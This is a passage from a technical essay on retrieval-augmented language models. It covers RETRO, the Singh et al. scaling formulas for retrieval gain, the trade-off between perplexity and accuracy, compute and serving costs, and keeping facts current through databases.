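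These accounts describe training in general, so the conclusion about retrieval is an inference. They also don't show that post-training is cheap. SemiAnalysis describes the laboratories as intent on scaling up reinforcement-learning compute, and a long reinforcement-learning run may tie up as many chips as a pre-training run. In Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025), Josh McGrath of OpenAI discusses the complexities of such runs compared with pre-training.

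RETRO's lookups can run in advance because the training text never changes. In reinforcement learning, the queries depend on what the model writes, so the searches have to run during training. Reinforcement learning needs far fewer lookups, though. A million attempts with three searches each make 3 million lookups, about one for every 5,000 that RETRO needs for a trillion tokens. At 10 milliseconds each, they would take a little over eight hours even if run one at a time.

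Post-training therefore helps iteration mostly because developers can reuse the base model. This advantage would remain even if a round of search training took as long as pre-training, although the team in the example above would complete far fewer rounds.

### A budget for complexity

Sebastian Borgeaud, the first author of the RETRO paper, went on to lead pre-training for Google's Gemini 3. In a December 2025 interview, summarised in The MAD Podcast's *Inside Gemini 3*, he said that researchers have "a certain budget of complexity" and can accumulate only so much research risk before things go wrong. His team often chooses a slightly simpler version of an idea over the best-performing one.

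Retrieval throughout pre-training would use up much of such a budget, though Borgeaud was describing research ideas in general. RETRO needs an embedder, a database, saved neighbours, a rule that stops it retrieving its own source text, an encoder and extra attention layers. These parts have to keep working while other people change the rest of the system. According to Borgeaud, 150 to 200 people work on Gemini's pre-training day to day, across data, model design, infrastructure and evaluation. If the data team revises the corpus, someone has to update the saved neighbours before the next run.

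The benefit of retrieval during pre-training would have to justify the extra effort. RETRO reduced the loss on newly written Wikipedia articles by 6%, and adding retrieval after pre-training recovered most of RETRO's gain in text prediction. A team could reasonably add search afterwards for simplicity, even if it believed that retrieval during pre-training worked slightly better.

AI agents may make a complicated pre-training system easier to maintain. Borgeaud expected them to take over much of the daily work of running experiments, monitoring them and analysing the results. But the team would still need the compute for every run and have to wait for it to finish.

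### How much training a database can replace

Retrieving text from a database can replace some training, and *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, by Karan Singh and his co-authors, measures how much. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, without retrieval. They then tested the models on nine benchmarks, with and without five retrieved passages in the prompt, and varied the size of the database.

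Singh and his co-authors first fitted a formula for models without retrieval:

L(N, D) = A × (N / 10⁹)^−α + B × (D / 10⁹)^−β + L₀

L is the perplexity of the correct answer, so lower is better. N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to each benchmark. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as the training text grows, and L₀ is the value L approaches as both grow.

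A database of R tokens lowers L by

gain = C × (N / 10⁹)^−δ × (D / 10N)^−ζ × log(1 + η × R / 10⁹)

The gain depends on model size through the exponent δ and on training tokens per parameter through the exponent ζ. On Natural Questions, δ is 0.60, so a model ten times as large gets about a quarter of the perplexity gain if it has the same number of training tokens per parameter. The exponent ζ is 0.26 on the same benchmark, so a model with ten times as many training tokens per parameter gets just over half of the gain. On seven of the nine benchmarks, small and lightly trained models gained the most by this measure.

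The logarithm means that returns diminish as the database grows. With the fitted η of 10⁶, the logarithm is 13.8 for a database of one billion tokens, and doubling the database adds only 0.7, or 5%. Across the experiments, a database with one token per parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain, and the largest databases had up to 20 tokens per parameter.

The formula describes the results reasonably well. Singh and his co-authors held out all the results for some pairings of model and amount of training, and predicted them with an average error of 6.3%. A simpler formula that gave every model the same gain had an error of 7.0%, and one without a retrieval term had 9.2%. For model sizes they left out of the fit, the error was 11%, mostly because of poor predictions for the smallest model. On every benchmark, the fitted η reached 10⁶, the highest value they allowed, so the experiments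 don't show how small a database could be before the benefit disappears.

If one token per parameter were enough for larger models too, a model with 7.5 billion parameters would need a database of 7.5 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of RETRO's 1.75 trillion. Embedding and searching it would take far less compute. But the databases were random samples of web text, and a sample of a few billion tokens will lack most obscure facts. Performance may have levelled off quickly partly because the benchmarks needed only common knowledge or because the retrieved passages helped in some general way. A developer building a system for rare facts shouldn't rely on the 91%.

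### New text or text the model has already read

A developer with a fixed collection of text can train on all of it or keep some back for the retrieval database. Keeping some back would help fairly little, since Singh et al.'s larger models got 72% to 92% as much gain from retrieving text they had trained on as from retrieving unseen text. The advantage of unseen text was greatest for models with little training and generally approached zero as training continued.

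Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the model access to text it had already read but could not recall well enough. Fang and colleagues' gain on MMLU, equivalent to using about five times the training computation, suggests the same at a larger scale.

This saves money because a developer can reuse text they have already collected and cleaned. It also weakens a suggestion in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* that future developers might divide their corpus into text to learn and text to look up. A developer who trains on and indexes the whole corpus loses 8% to 28% of the retrieval gain, but the model learns from all the text. Keeping text out of training makes more sense when the developer can't afford to train on it, or when the text changes often or must remain deletable.

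### Better perplexity or more correct answers

Singh and his co-authors fitted the same formula to the share of wrong answers on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Both exponents were negative on all six, meaning that larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval. On five of the six, this was the opposite of the pattern in perplexity.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each answer option is one token. After reading the passages, a small model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.001 to 0.01, and that of its most probable wrong option from 0.02 to 0.05. The perplexity of the correct option falls tenfold, but the model still chooses the wrong one. A large model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.30 to 0.36, while its most probable wrong option stays at 0.33. The perplexity of the correct option falls by only a sixth, but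 the model now answers correctly.

Singh and his co-authors found that the reversal arises when the other answer options enter the comparison. When they measured the probability of the correct option relative to the others, the trends matched accuracy on five of the six benchmarks. Accuracy is the better guide for a developer who wants right answers, so retrieval may not lose its value as models grow. But this evidence comes only from multiple-choice tests and from models of at most 3 billion parameters. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where the model writes the answer itself, the share of exact matches hardly changed, so the researchers could not fit the formula to it.

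These results also complicate comparisons such as RETRO's, in which a small model with retrieval has the same perplexity as a larger one without it. The small model may still give fewer correct answers.

### Text saved is not computation saved

To express a database's value in training text, Singh and his co-authors calculated how many training tokens each database token replaces:

σ = (D_eff − D) / R

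σ is the number of additional training tokens, per database token, that an ordinary model would need to match the model with retrieval. On Natural Questions, σ was 0.23 for models with about one training token per parameter, 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred. At ten training tokens per parameter, a database of a billion tokens therefore replaced about 2.7 billion additional training tokens. Across all the benchmarks, a database token began to replace more than one training token at about five training tokens per parameter.

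The ratio rises partly because extra training text helps less the more a model has already been trained. A database that gives only a small improvement can then seem very efficient, because matching it would take a great deal of extra text. On CommonsenseQA, where extra training text improved the score very slowly, σ was above 1,000 at ten tokens per parameter. The size of the gain therefore matters as well as the ratio.

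The researchers also note that σ measures efficiency per token of text and leaves out computation and serving costs. The results look less favourable to small models when computation is included. With the 8-billion-parameter embedder, embedding the largest database took 11.85 times as much computation as training the 30-million-parameter model. The ratio was 0.73 for the 728-million-parameter model and 0.24 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

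The corpus needs to be embedded only once, but every question requires more computation. In this setup, each search embeds a query of perhaps 128 tokens and can fill the model's 4,096-token input with retrieved passages. A million questions take 2.0% as much computation as the largest pre-training run of the 1-billion-parameter model, and 2.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model. After about 50 million questions, retrieval has used as much computation as pre-training, and a widely used assistant can receive far more questions than that.

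### When a smaller model is cheaper to serve

The hope behind retrieval is that a small model with a database can replace a large one. Suppose the small model has n parameters, the large one has N, a conversation has t tokens, and retrieval adds c tokens to the small model's input. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, the small model is cheaper when

n × (t + c) < N × t, or c / t < N / n − 1

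In the NVIDIA reproduction of RETRO, retrieval improved perplexity about as much as tripling the parameters. If the total input is limited to three times the length of the conversation, a 500-token conversation leaves room for 1,000 retrieved tokens. That is enough for one of the 900-token passages in Singh's experiments but not for five.

The rule is rough. It is too strict on retrieval because it counts reading a token the same as writing one, although a model can read its input in parallel but has to write one token at a time. It is too generous because it ignores the computation for searching and assumes that equal perplexity means equal quality.

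RETRO avoids most of this computation because its small encoder reads each retrieved token with less than 1% of what the largest decoder would need, though the cross-attention layers add more. RETRO++'s lead over the original RETRO suggests that this lighter processing lowers accuracy. The saving comes from RETRO's architecture, which a developer can add to a finished model.

A smaller model also saves memory. Its weights have to sit in a GPU's fast, expensive memory while it runs, whereas a database can use cheaper storage. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, a database of 20 billion tokens takes 3.0 gigabytes for compressed vectors, 1.1 gigabytes for the index's cluster centres and up to 80 gigabytes for the text, which can go on disk. RETRO's full database needs 93 terabytes because it has nearly 90 times as many tokens and its vectors take up more space per token.

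For personal information, keeping facts outside the weights has a clearer advantage. In *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, a podcast episode, Google's Oriol Vinyals argues that memory kept outside the model, organised like a file system, is more practical than memory in the weights when serving a model at scale. One copy of the weights can serve many users, each with their own files. If personal information were stored in the weights, the provider would need to keep and load separate weight changes for every user.

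### Keeping facts up to date

Updating a database takes much less compute than training. By the rules of thumb above, embedding a billion tokens of new documents takes about 15 minutes of GPU time with the 110-million-parameter embedder and about 18 GPU-hours with the 8-billion-parameter one. Pre-training the 7.5-billion-parameter model again would take about 51,000 GPU-hours. Retraining from scratch for each batch of news would be impractical, and fine-tuning new facts into the weights can disturb what the model already knows.

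Early and late retrieval both allow a system's information to be updated without retraining the model. RETRO can search a new database, and Lewis and colleagues updated their system's answers about world leaders by replacing its copy of Wikipedia. Co-LMLM is harder to maintain, because fine-tuning the language model may require computing new vectors for all 2.2 billion entries in its larger database.

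Search can also keep a base model useful for longer. A company that builds on the same pre-trained model for 18 months can get recent facts from the web. But the weights still hold the older facts, and a model trained before a law changed may answer from them without searching. Updating the database doesn't correct the answer in that case.
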